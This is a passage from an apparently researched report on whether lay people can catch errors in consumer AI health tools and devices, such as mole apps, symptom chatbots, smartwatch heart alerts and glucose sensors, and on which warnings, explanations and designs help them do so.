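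The AI did not significantly improve people's choice of what to do next. AI users were slightly more likely than the control group to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have (30% against 27%). The dermatologists' list raised the share of right choices only from 60% to 63.5%. Even with that list, only 36% of participants named the condition correctly, so better AI would not have solved the whole problem.

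The published summary does not separate cases where the prototype was right from those where it was wrong, so readers cannot tell whether anyone noticed a wrong suggestion. Google was also testing its own product, and both Sayres and Liu reported owning stock in the company, according to ConsultantLive. A trial listed in the US registry of clinical studies may provide more evidence. It compares people who use the Chinese model DeepSeek for self-diagnosis with people who use a search engine (Syfrah reproduces the entry). Participants answer once without help and once with it, so the results should show how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one.

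### How much the filtering is worth

Three of the experiments provide an estimate of how selectively lay people reject wrong outputs. The last column applies the override test and assumes that people would be equally selective regardless of the system's accuracy.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Ratio | Improves accuracy only if the system is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
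| Denecke and Gabarron, written answers | 58% | 14% | 4.3 | 81% of the time |
| Xu and colleagues, moles | 29–58% | 15–21% | 2–3 | 67–74% of the time |
| Bean and colleagues, chatbot suggestions | 44% | 31% | 1.4 | 58% of the time |

The three tasks differ too much to rank, and the estimates for moles and chatbot suggestions rest on the assumptions already described. But all three suggest that lay people are better than chance at noticing wrong advice, and that their judgment would make a system more accurate only if the system were so poor that a regulator would be unlikely to approve it. In the chatbot experiment, filtering did improve the lists slightly, because only about a third of the individual suggestions were correct to begin with.

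Overrides that lower accuracy can still be worthwhile if they catch melanomas. Judging that requires knowing how often lay people reject a wrong "harmless" label, but neither the preprint's main results nor the accounts of the published article include that figure.

### The age of the models

The language models in these experiments are all more than two years and several generations behind the best ones of late 2026. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. GPT-4V, which wrote the explanations of the mole labels, is older than GPT-4o. The HealthTap experiments appeared as a preprint in August 2024.

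Newer models make fewer medical errors, and one that asked about the onset of a headache would prevent some of the failures in the transcripts, but it is harder to predict how much users would benefit. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

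There is less reason to expect better models to improve users' ability to detect errors. A more accurate system does not increase what a user asking about a mole already knows about moles. Its remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice.

### Invented patients and real decisions

In all of the experiments on error detection, people judged cases that were not their own, so they lacked some of the evidence a real user has. The participants who judged moles, for example, did not know the patient's age or the mole's history. Someone checking their own mole would know both, and might catch errors that the participants missed.

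In other ways the experiments were easier than real life. The participants who judged moles received a tutorial first and knew they were looking for melanomas. Half of the images showed one, whereas nearly every mole that people photograph at home is harmless. Chatbot users had a written summary of their symptoms, while a real patient first has to notice them. Bean and colleagues also point out that their scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of a dangerous illness.

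Choosing between "melanoma" and "harmless mole" on a screen also differs from deciding whether to take a morning off work to have a mole checked. A participant loses nothing by rejecting the AI's advice, but a real user who rejects it may have to pay for an appointment or wait months for one. It is therefore unclear whether the proportions in these experiments are higher or lower than they would be at home.

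Research on people with their own health problems fills only part of this gap. In a separate Google study, 110 people with skin concerns used an app and then saw a clinician immediately afterwards. They became much better at naming their condition, though most still could not name it. Clinicians considered the app's suggestions generally consistent with their own assessment in 86% of cases (summarised by Sayres and Liu). Because every participant saw a clinician, none had to catch a wrong suggestion alone.

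In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants from a representative UK sample of 2,302 discussed health or other personal matters with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. The proportion was still about 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. People who say in a survey that they would follow an answer may therefore mean it. But these figures do not separate good advice from bad, so they do not show how often people were wrong to follow it.

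A conclusive trial would require researchers to give people wrong advice about their own health and see whether they noticed. No ethics committee is likely to approve that for a suspected melanoma, so the best evidence on real decisions comes from products that people already use at home.

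## What people do with the readings of health devices at home

Much of the evidence on how lay people respond to a health device in daily life comes from smartwatches that check for atrial fibrillation. According to the American College of Cardiology, the Apple Watch looks for the disorder with tachograms, short records of the intervals between heartbeats. It normally takes one every two hours, and only if the wearer is still enough. After an irregular tachogram, it takes them more often. It notifies the wearer if five or six tachograms within 48 hours are irregular, but two that are not irregular reset the process. Requiring repeated irregular readings should reduce false alarms, but short episodes may not trigger an alert.

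### The Apple Heart Study

Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, recruited 419,297 people who said they did not have atrial fibrillation. Apple funded the study. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 participants (0.52%) received a notification of an irregular pulse. The researchers arranged a remote consultation for them and mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to seven days. Only 450 people returned patches with usable data, and 34% of those patches showed atrial fibrillation.

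Some of the 66% of alerts that the patch did not confirm may have been correct, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and participants put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notification. Perez and colleagues therefore also looked at notifications that arrived while people were wearing the patch. The ECG showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment for 84% of these notifications.

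The 84% figure has the opposite weakness, because everyone wearing a patch had already received one alert. About a third of them had atrial fibrillation that week, a far higher proportion than among ordinary wearers. A second alert in this group is more likely to be correct than a first alert in the general public. The share of first alerts that were correct is unknown.

Of the 1,376 notified participants who returned a survey after 90 days, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study. Others may have felt that the study's own consultation was enough. People tend to expect more of themselves when the question is hypothetical. *Key stakeholder views on atrial fibrillation screening*, a review from 2026, cites a study in which 92% of consumers said they would consult a health professional about a diagnosis from a consumer device.

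### Patients who went to the Mayo Clinic

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, studied people who had already sought care. Muoio reports in *Apple Watch's abnormal pulse feature driving many unnecessary healthcare visits* that they searched clinical notes from December 2018 to April 2019 for "Apple Watch" and found 264 patients whose notes suggested that the watch had detected an abnormal pulse. Doctors newly diagnosed 11.4% of them, or about 30 people, with a heart-rhythm problem that called for action.

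Only 15.5% of the patients, about 41 people, had an alert explicitly recorded in their notes. The rest may have had an unrecorded alert or checked their pulse on the watch themselves. Among the patients with a recorded alert, 15% received such a diagnosis, so doctors had to examine about seven people to find one case, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.5). Fifteen of the patients with a recorded alert had no symptoms, and doctors found a problem in one of them.

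The researchers took these results as a sign of a high false positive rate, but a visit without a new diagnosis does not prove that the watch was wrong, because an episode could have ended before the examination. Also, 22% of the 264 patients already had atrial fibrillation, so an alert could be correct without leading to a new diagnosis. FDA had not cleared the feature for those patients or for the 8.7% who were younger than 22. Both groups had either missed or disregarded that restriction, and the watch had not blocked them from using the feature.

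Wearables may also lead to more care for people who already have a diagnosis. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared wearable users with non-users among 16,320 patients with atrial fibrillation over 90 days. The two groups had similar pulse rates, but the users received significantly more health care, in particular more ablations (procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue). The comparison was observational, and patients already considering a procedure may be more inclined to buy a wearable.

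### A trial in which nurses read the recordings

*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) describes EQUAL, the first randomised trial of this kind of screening in older people at high risk of stroke. The researchers enrolled 437 patients (median age 75) with no known atrial fibrillation at two Dutch centres. They assigned 219 to wear an Apple Watch for six months and 218 to standard care. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 patients in the watch group (9.6%) and 5 in the control group (2.3%).

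Participants' role was limited to wearing the watch for at least 12 hours a day and recording a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or received an irregular pulse notification. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, two trained cardiac nurses read each recording within 24 hours, discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist and telephoned the patient if the cardiologist confirmed a problem. The treating cardiologist made all treatment decisions.

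TCTMD reports that 37 patients in this trial made at least one watch ECG with an initial label of atrial fibrillation. Doctors diagnosed the disorder in 20 of them, a positive predictive value of 54%. Reports that nearly half of the alerts were false are slightly inaccurate, because this figure counts patients with a labelled ECG rather than pulse notifications or individual ECGs. Participants recorded a median of 21 ECGs each, so the 17 patients without a diagnosis could include someone with twenty correct results and one wrong one.

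The false labels did not lead to a surge in hospital visits. ACC's *EQUAL* (2026) reports that 5.9% of the watch group and 8.3% of the control group visited an emergency department, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nurses screened the recordings, so patients did not have to decide alone what a label meant. People who buy the same watch in a shop usually have no such service. The trial was too small to show whether earlier diagnosis prevented strokes, with two major cardiovascular events in each group. Apple lent the watches for the trial.

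### Why a wearer cannot tell whether an alert is correct

The proportion of correct alerts depends on how common the condition is among the people wearing the device, as well as on the device itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a watch has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 98%. It then alerts 98 of every 100 wearers who have the condition and 2 of every 100 who do not. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of wearers with the condition, the positive predictive value is

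*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The fraction is the share of wearers who get a correct alert divided by the share who get any alert. For 10,000 wearers, the results are as follows.

| Wearers with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49 | 199 | 20% | 1 |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 84% | 20 |

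In the middle row, 200 people have the condition and 9,800 do not. The watch correctly alerts 196 of the 200 (98%) and falsely alerts 196 of the 9,800 (2%). When only 0.5% have the condition, false alerts outnumber correct ones by four to one, although the watch is equally accurate.

The watch shows the same message for the 49 correct alerts and the 199 false ones. A wearer who has read that the watch is 98% accurate may well assume that an alert is 98% likely to be right. To work out the true figure, they would need to know how common undiagnosed atrial fibrillation is among people like them, which even a doctor might have to look up. Even then, they would know only the odds that their alert was right, as with the mole app's average accuracy.

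The Dutch trial shows how badly a figure measured in one group can mislead people in another. Of the 198 patients in the watch group who did not receive a diagnosis, 17 (about 9%) had a false label at some point. If that rate and the trial's detection rate also held in a population where 0.5% had atrial fibrillation, only about one in twenty people with a labelled ECG would have it, compared with about one in two in the trial. This is a rough estimate, because younger people may well get fewer false labels. Buyers are often much younger than the trial's participants. The average age was 41 in the Apple Heart Study and 35 in a similar study of Huawei devices, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* FDA's rule for over-the-counter ECG software lets manufacturers report positive predictive value instead of specificity, and a value from a trial of 75-year-olds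 would give a 35-year-old far too much confidence in an alert.

A high share of false alerts is no reason to ignore one, because a wearer who cannot check an alert can still sensibly see a doctor about it. The same is true of a "suspicious" mole.

### Following advice, worrying and relying too much

A visit to the doctor after a false alert is an error of commission, but it is rarely good evidence of automation bias. Manufacturers of over-the-counter heart-rhythm software have to show that users understand when to seek care, so a wearer who books an appointment after an alert is using the product as intended. The wearer would show automation bias by giving the alert more weight than it deserved, for example by taking a relative's blood thinners without seeing a doctor, or by continuing to believe the watch after a week of ECG monitoring had found nothing. The Mayo Clinic notes show that patients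 came in, but we cannot tell from a visit alone how much they trusted the watch.

A person can doubt an alert and still feel anxious about it. Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure*, studied people who had received an Apple Watch and a home blood-pressure monitor, and asked them to get in touch after any irregular heart rate notification. Of the 76 people they assessed, 32 reported anxiety about the notification, which was mild for 26 and moderate for six. Only five of the 76 turned out to have atrial fibrillation, and medical records over the next three years revealed one more case.

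Most of these alarms came from the blood-pressure monitor, so they are weak evidence about the watch. Of the 86 people in the final group, 71 had an alarm from the monitor alone and only one had an alarm from the watch alone. The study is more useful for showing what lay people can contribute to a check. The participants could take a second measurement at home, but they needed someone else to interpret it. The researchers asked 74 participants to record six ECGs on their watches, and 55 did. A clinician then read the recordings and sent a seven-day monitor to the few people with abnormal or unclear results.

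Without a clinician, people judge readings by how they feel. For *Between algorithmic alerts and bodily sensations*, Tong, Luo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 heart patients in Wuhan, China, who wore smartwatches or fitness bands after an operation to open a blocked artery. Eighteen had received an alert, including ones about heart rate, sleep and blood oxygen. Patients tended to believe an alert when it coincided with chest tightness or palpitations, and to doubt it when they felt well. One wondered if they had worn the watch incorrectly. Another, whose last check-up had gone well, asked, "Which one is accurate, the watch or the examination?"

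Comparing an alert with one's symptoms is reasonable, but it works badly for atrial fibrillation. ACC reports that 12 of the 21 patients diagnosed in the watch group of the Dutch trial had no symptoms. Wearers who dismissed every alert that came without symptoms would therefore miss more than half of these diagnoses. All five patients diagnosed in the control group had symptoms, which is probably why doctors found their condition without a watch.

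Some of the patients in Wuhan also waited to see whether an alert would recur, or asked their children about it first. One felt that going to the doctor over a single beep was "making too much of it". They did not know whether the hospital recognised the watch's data or who was responsible for responding to an alert. Several became less nervous as alerts recurred and nothing happened. The study interviewed only 23 people, all with serious heart disease and regular hospital contact, so it cannot show how common such reactions are. But their accounts suggest that users do not always trust devices too much, and ignoring a correct alert is as harmful as never receiving one.

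### When there is no alert

Errors of omission are harder to study, because a person who stays at home after seeing nothing unusual on their watch leaves no record. The Apple Heart Study mailed patches only to participants who had received a notification, so it could estimate how many alerts were correct but not how many cases the watch had missed among the more than 400,000 other participants.

The lack of an alert is fairly weak evidence of a normal heart rhythm. In the manufacturer's validation study, the watch detected atrial fibrillation with a sensitivity of 88% compared with a continuous ECG patch, according to ACC. Sensitivity may be lower in daily life. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two smartwatches in patients who had recently had a stroke. Detection depended largely on how long the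 episodes lasted and how long the patients wore the device. A man who charges his watch overnight gets no alert for an episode at 3 a.m., and the watch doesn't show the next morning that it missed one.

Alerts for high blood pressure are a clearer case, because researchers have calculated what their absence means. FDA cleared the Apple Watch's hypertension feature in September 2025. In Apple's own validation study, about 59% of people with undiagnosed hypertension would not have received an alert, and about 8% of people without it would have received a false one. Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania applied these rates to a national survey of American adults who were unaware of having high blood pressure. University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives the resulting probabilities that a person has the condition:

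| Group | Before using the watch | After an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Adults aged 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

Alerts are most useful to the older group, and so are cuff measurements when no alert comes. A 65-year-old who never receives an alert still has about a one in three chance of having high blood pressure. Among all eligible adults, the chance is about 69% after an alert and 21% without one, according to MedTech Dive.

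The researchers warn that people who receive no alert may feel reassured and skip a proper test with a cuff, but their study did not measure whether anyone does. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* raises a similar concern about heart rhythms, also without counting cases. Apple's algorithm can distinguish atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm but cannot detect a heart attack, so someone who does not know this could be reassured by a normal result while having one.

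Home foetal Dopplers, an older consumer device without AI, offer a little direct evidence. Pregnant women use them to listen for their baby's heartbeat. A woman who notices that her baby is moving less may hear a heartbeat, or mistake her own pulse for one, and put off going to hospital. *A qualitative study exploring patient and healthcare practitioner perspectives* cites a warning about unsupervised use that the *BMJ* published in 2009, based on two pregnant women. In specialist programmes for certain high-risk pregnancies, women use similar equipment at home under firm rules. They typically check the baby's heart rate twice a day and contact the clinical team if it is above 180 beats per minute, below 100, or impossible to find. Those rules make a missing reading a reason to call, whereas on a watch, a lack of readings looks much like a lack of abnormal readings.

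The evidence that normal readings or missing alerts lead people to neglect their health is therefore weak. The slightly lower rate of emergency visits in the Dutch trial does not show whether this happens, because earlier treatment could have prevented some visits, reassurance could have discouraged others, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A better test would compare how often wearers and non-wearers with the same symptoms see a doctor, or how often they attend routine blood-pressure checks.

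### Glucose sensors and the finger-prick test

People with diabetes are much better placed to check a device, because they can compare their glucose sensor with a finger-prick meter that works independently of it. The meter measures glucose in blood from the fingertip, while the sensor measures it in the fluid under the skin. A fault in the sensor does not affect the meter, so users can tell from a large disagreement that something is wrong, even if they do not know how the sensor converts its signal into a number.

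Even so, the devices can give wrong readings, as a recall that began in late 2025 shows. Abbott Diabetes Care found that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the wearer's true glucose level, and wrote to customers on 24 November 2025. As of 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. FDA placed the recall in its most serious class in February 2026.

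These figures are worldwide. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*, which used an earlier count of more than 700 injuries, reported that about 60 of those injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. About 3 million sensors were affected. These numbers can't be used to calculate a risk per person, because one person uses many sensors in a year. Also, "associated" does not mean that the fault caused each injury or death.

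A falsely low glucose reading can lead the wearer to make errors of commission, such as eating sugar they don't need or skipping or delaying an insulin dose. It can also keep a high-glucose alarm from sounding, and a wearer who does nothing as a result makes an error of omission. If the sensor sends its readings to an insulin pump that adjusts doses automatically, the wearer may not make any decision at all.

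FDA does not report how many of the people who came to harm had checked their readings with a finger-prick test. It describes the danger as incorrect readings that go undetected over an extended period, which suggests that some wearers did not check or checked too late. The notice does not show whether they had a meter within reach, trusted the sensor over their symptoms, or noticed nothing unusual.

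A careful person might have had good reasons not to check. Abbott sells these sensors to replace blood glucose tests for most treatment decisions, and avoiding finger pricks is a large part of their appeal. The FDA advises patients to use a meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, so the check depends on the wearer first becoming suspicious. A very low reading an hour after a large meal might make them suspicious, but moderately low readings all week might not. People who have had diabetes for a long time sometimes stop feeling the warning signs of low glucose, so they would not find it odd that they weren't shaky.

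Looking at more readings from the same sensor would not have helped much either. The FDA recommends that users consider trends and several values in sequence, which is sensible when the sensor works. But if a sensor consistently reads too low, its readings may still agree with one another. Repeated readings, like repeated photographs of a mole, can reveal random errors but not an error that the device makes every time.

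The recall also gave patients a way to check their sensors that needed no medical judgment. They could enter the serial number on a website, learn whether the sensor might be faulty and request a free replacement. But they could do this only after the manufacturer had found the fault and told them about it. Until then, the finger-prick test was their best protection.

### Public defibrillators

Many airports, stations and offices keep an automated external defibrillator on a wall for use when someone's heart suddenly stops pumping blood. A bystander switches it on and sticks two pads to the person's chest. The device analyses the heart rhythm and determines whether an electric shock can correct it. If so, it charges and tells the bystander to stand clear and press a button. Otherwise, the button does nothing. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves.

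Nobody expects the bystander who presses a defibrillator's shock button to know whether the device's analysis is right, even though they look like an overseer approving its decision. They have no ECG training and no time. They could refuse to press the button, but they would be guessing at the heart rhythm, and the person could die if the shock was correctly advised. The manufacturer therefore has to make the analysis reliable before the device is installed, and the device has to block any shock that its analysis does not support.

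The bystander still has work that affects safety. They have to recognise that the person has collapsed and is not breathing normally, place the pads properly, give chest compressions, and make sure nobody is touching the person when the shock comes. An untrained adult can see these things or do them with spoken instructions. Pressing the button is the same kind of task, since its purpose is to let a human confirm that everyone is clear.

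Another reason for this arrangement is that using the device adds little risk, since a person in cardiac arrest will die within minutes without treatment. This reasoning does not apply to a mole app, whose user is usually healthy and has time to see a dermatologist. A wrong "harmless" label may persuade the user not to go.

### What makes a device checkable by a lay person

The most important feature is a second measurement that the user can interpret and that does not share the device's errors. A glucose meter provides one, and so does a blood-pressure cuff, which lets a wearer follow up a hypertension alert at home, although a firm diagnosis also requires a measurement at a clinic. The watch's ECG function is only a partial check on its pulse alerts. It uses a different signal, but it can catch only an episode that occurs during the 30-second recording. Its result may also need an expert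 reader, since 17 patients in the Dutch trial had false labels.

| Output | Second source available at home | Can a lay person interpret it? |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose reading | Finger-prick test | Yes |
| High blood-pressure alert | Cuff | Largely |
| Irregular pulse alert | 30-second watch ECG | Often not without a clinician |
| Label on a mole | None beyond symptoms | No |
| Defibrillator's analysis of the rhythm | None | No, and the device's safety does not depend on it |

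The user also needs time to check the reading. A person with diabetes can usually take a minute before an insulin dose, and someone who gets a blood-pressure alert from a wearable can take a week. A person who has collapsed cannot wait for a second opinion on a defibrillator's analysis.

Finally, something has to prompt the user to check. An alert does this, which is why a false alarm from a watch generally leads to nothing worse than worry and an unnecessary appointment. Users get no prompt when a device misses a case or gives a plausible but wrong reading. A 65-year-old with a blood pressure cuff at home can easily discover that their watch has missed their high blood pressure, if they measure it without waiting for an alert. For these errors, checking at fixed intervals protects people better than advice to check when something seems wrong.

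## Whether warnings, explanations and product design make lay oversight work

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and find little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers named only this one. Awareness of the bias alone would not enable a lay user to judge whether an AI system has labelled a mole correctly.

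### Duties that assume an employer

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly. Only the provider has an explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias, but it occurs where the deployer's staff work. Psychologists trace it partly to the interface, which the provider designs, and also to workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers should include making them aware of the bias. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as a simple notice to the overseer, a reading they reject because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

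At home, nobody does the deployer's share. The man may be tired when he checks his mole, and the manufacturer can influence only what he sees on the screen and in the instructions. Even training might not protect him. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme and then worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free suggestions.

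It is also hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows a bias, because psychologists need many data points to establish one. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could review the conditions of oversight and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A man who checks three moles a year makes too few decisions to analyse, and a time stamp showing that he looked at the label for two seconds proves little if a longer look would not have helped. His case is easier in one respect, because a biopsy can usually settle whether a mole was a melanoma, while people may disagree about whether a hiring tool's output was fair. A manufacturer can therefore test before sale how often a group of lay users catches known errors.

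Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI. Standards bodies were still drafting the standards in July 2025. Such a clause would oblige providers to keep up with new findings, including those on other biases such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. They worry that a rule aimed only at automation bias could lead overseers to reject too many correct outputs. Testing each oversight arrangement would be the "gold standard", but they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

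### Catching errors and trusting less

If a remedy leads people to reject more wrong outputs, they may have become better at recognising errors or just more suspicious of all outputs. Researchers can distinguish these two explanations only if they also count how many correct outputs people reject.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports such a study with 400 people recruited online. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information, a third saw it with highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's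 first answer.

| Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 1.3 |
| With disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 1.9 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 1.3 |
| Answer implied | 63% | 42% | 1.5 |

People who saw the highlighting rejected far more of the wrong advice but also far more of the right advice, so the ratio did not change. The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, but it did not do so in a second task, in which participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar.

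*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. That is a ratio of 1.4, but the override test requires a ratio above 3 for a system this accurate. Accuracy fell from 75% to about 64%. Richer interfaces led people to agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

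### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning is supposed to make users doubt an output enough to check it. It is the cheapest remedy, which may be why it is so common. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false statements by chatbots and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects.

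In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and 15.3% of the time without it. They gave the advice little weight to begin with, so the warning could not have reduced their trust much.

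Lay people may respond differently, but the evidence on them is not much better. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people, most of whom read a misleading article about economics written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer affected neither readers' trust in AI nor the article's influence on their reasoning. A longer warning, which explained why AI produces false claims, lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce it. A similar warning could make the man with the mole more aware that AI makes mistakes without better protecting him against a particular one. The app cannot correct a wrong label unless someone discovers the error.

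The content of advice may matter more than its label. In the experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice, whether it was attributed to a nurse or an AI. A man who already thinks his mole looks fine may therefore readily believe an AI that calls it harmless, even if a warning appears below the answer.

Warnings about specific weaknesses are more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. If the mole app often missed melanomas with little pigment, it could warn users not to rely on a "harmless" label for a pink mole, since a lay person can see that a mole is pink. But the manufacturer has to know about the weakness to warn users about it, and if it knows, it can program the app to withhold the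 label instead.

### Explanations

An explanation helps users catch errors if they can check it more easily than they can do the task themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but anyone can follow a suggested route with a finger and see whether it runs into a wall.

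Lay users cannot check an explanation of a mole label this way. That may be why written explanations led participants in Xu and colleagues' study to follow labels more often, whether the labels were right or wrong.

Chatbots can link to sources, which are easier for users to check. In research that Blanchard and colleagues review, explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. A user who doubts a chatbot's claim about a medicine can open the health service's page and compare the two. But the man could not learn from a general source about melanomas whether his own mole is one.

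### Confidence displays

Users often don't know which outputs are most likely to be wrong, and showing them the system's confidence could help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust in a model that estimated house prices. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a language model's wording matched its internal confidence.

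Hedged wording alone is a poor signal of uncertainty. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the chatbot worded some answers confidently and others tentatively. On a seven-point scale of how confident the chatbot sounded, the confident answers averaged 4.9 and the tentative ones 5.0.

Numbers are more precise, but users may not know what to do with them. Suppose the app accurately reports that a mole is 97% likely to be harmless. Most people would probably feel reassured, but the remaining 3% chance of melanoma can be reason enough to see a doctor. If catching one melanoma is worth 100 needless visits, any chance above about 1% justifies a visit. The app can do this calculation itself and just advise a visit. Neither the number nor the advice helps when the app gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In the mole experiment, wrong labels misled the lay participants even though they saw the AI's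 confidence in each one.

### Asking for the user's judgment first

Cognitive forcing means designing a product so that users have to think before they accept its output, for instance by committing to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the technique also made people rely less on correct predictions. Nor does it always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce bias in judgments about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

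*First Impressions* cites a study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made predictions about diabetes more accurate. But in Bo and colleagues' experiment, every participant answered before seeing any advice, and those who saw plain advice still rejected less than half of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own answer. Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit for lay people from judging a mole before seeing the label.

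The man's answers to questions about bleeding, itching and change are more useful than his first guess about his mole. If the app asks these questions before it shows a label, a "harmless" label cannot influence his memory of whether the mole has grown. The app can then advise a visit to a doctor whenever he reports a warning sign, so he does not have to weigh the sign against the label himself.

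### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, so users never see many of the ones that could mislead them. Researchers call this selective prediction or abstention. Developers have often assumed that when the system withholds an output, people will decide as they would without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treated simulated patients with acute breathing failure. The AI estimated the likelihood of three possible causes, each with its own treatment. One group saw every estimate. For the other group, the AI replaced its wrong estimates, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". These were the results for the estimates that the AI withheld from the second group:

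| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message before continuing, yet some may have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, although the researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance.

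The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which estimates to withhold. A real product has to predict which of its outputs are wrong, so it will let some errors through. The mole app also differs because it gives only one result, so if it withholds that result, no other prediction remains to distract the user. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier study of a single-result system, on a conservation task, in which withholding results did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

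The larger problem is that a lay user has no fallback when the AI gives no result. A clinician can treat the patient without it, but the man cannot classify his own mole. If the screen shows only "no result", he may keep taking photographs until he gets an answer, or conclude that the app found nothing worrying.

### Automatic referral

Whenever the app declines to answer, it could advise the user to see a doctor or book the appointment itself. The user would then only have to follow the advice, not recognise a wrong label. But this works only if the app refers the right cases and people go.

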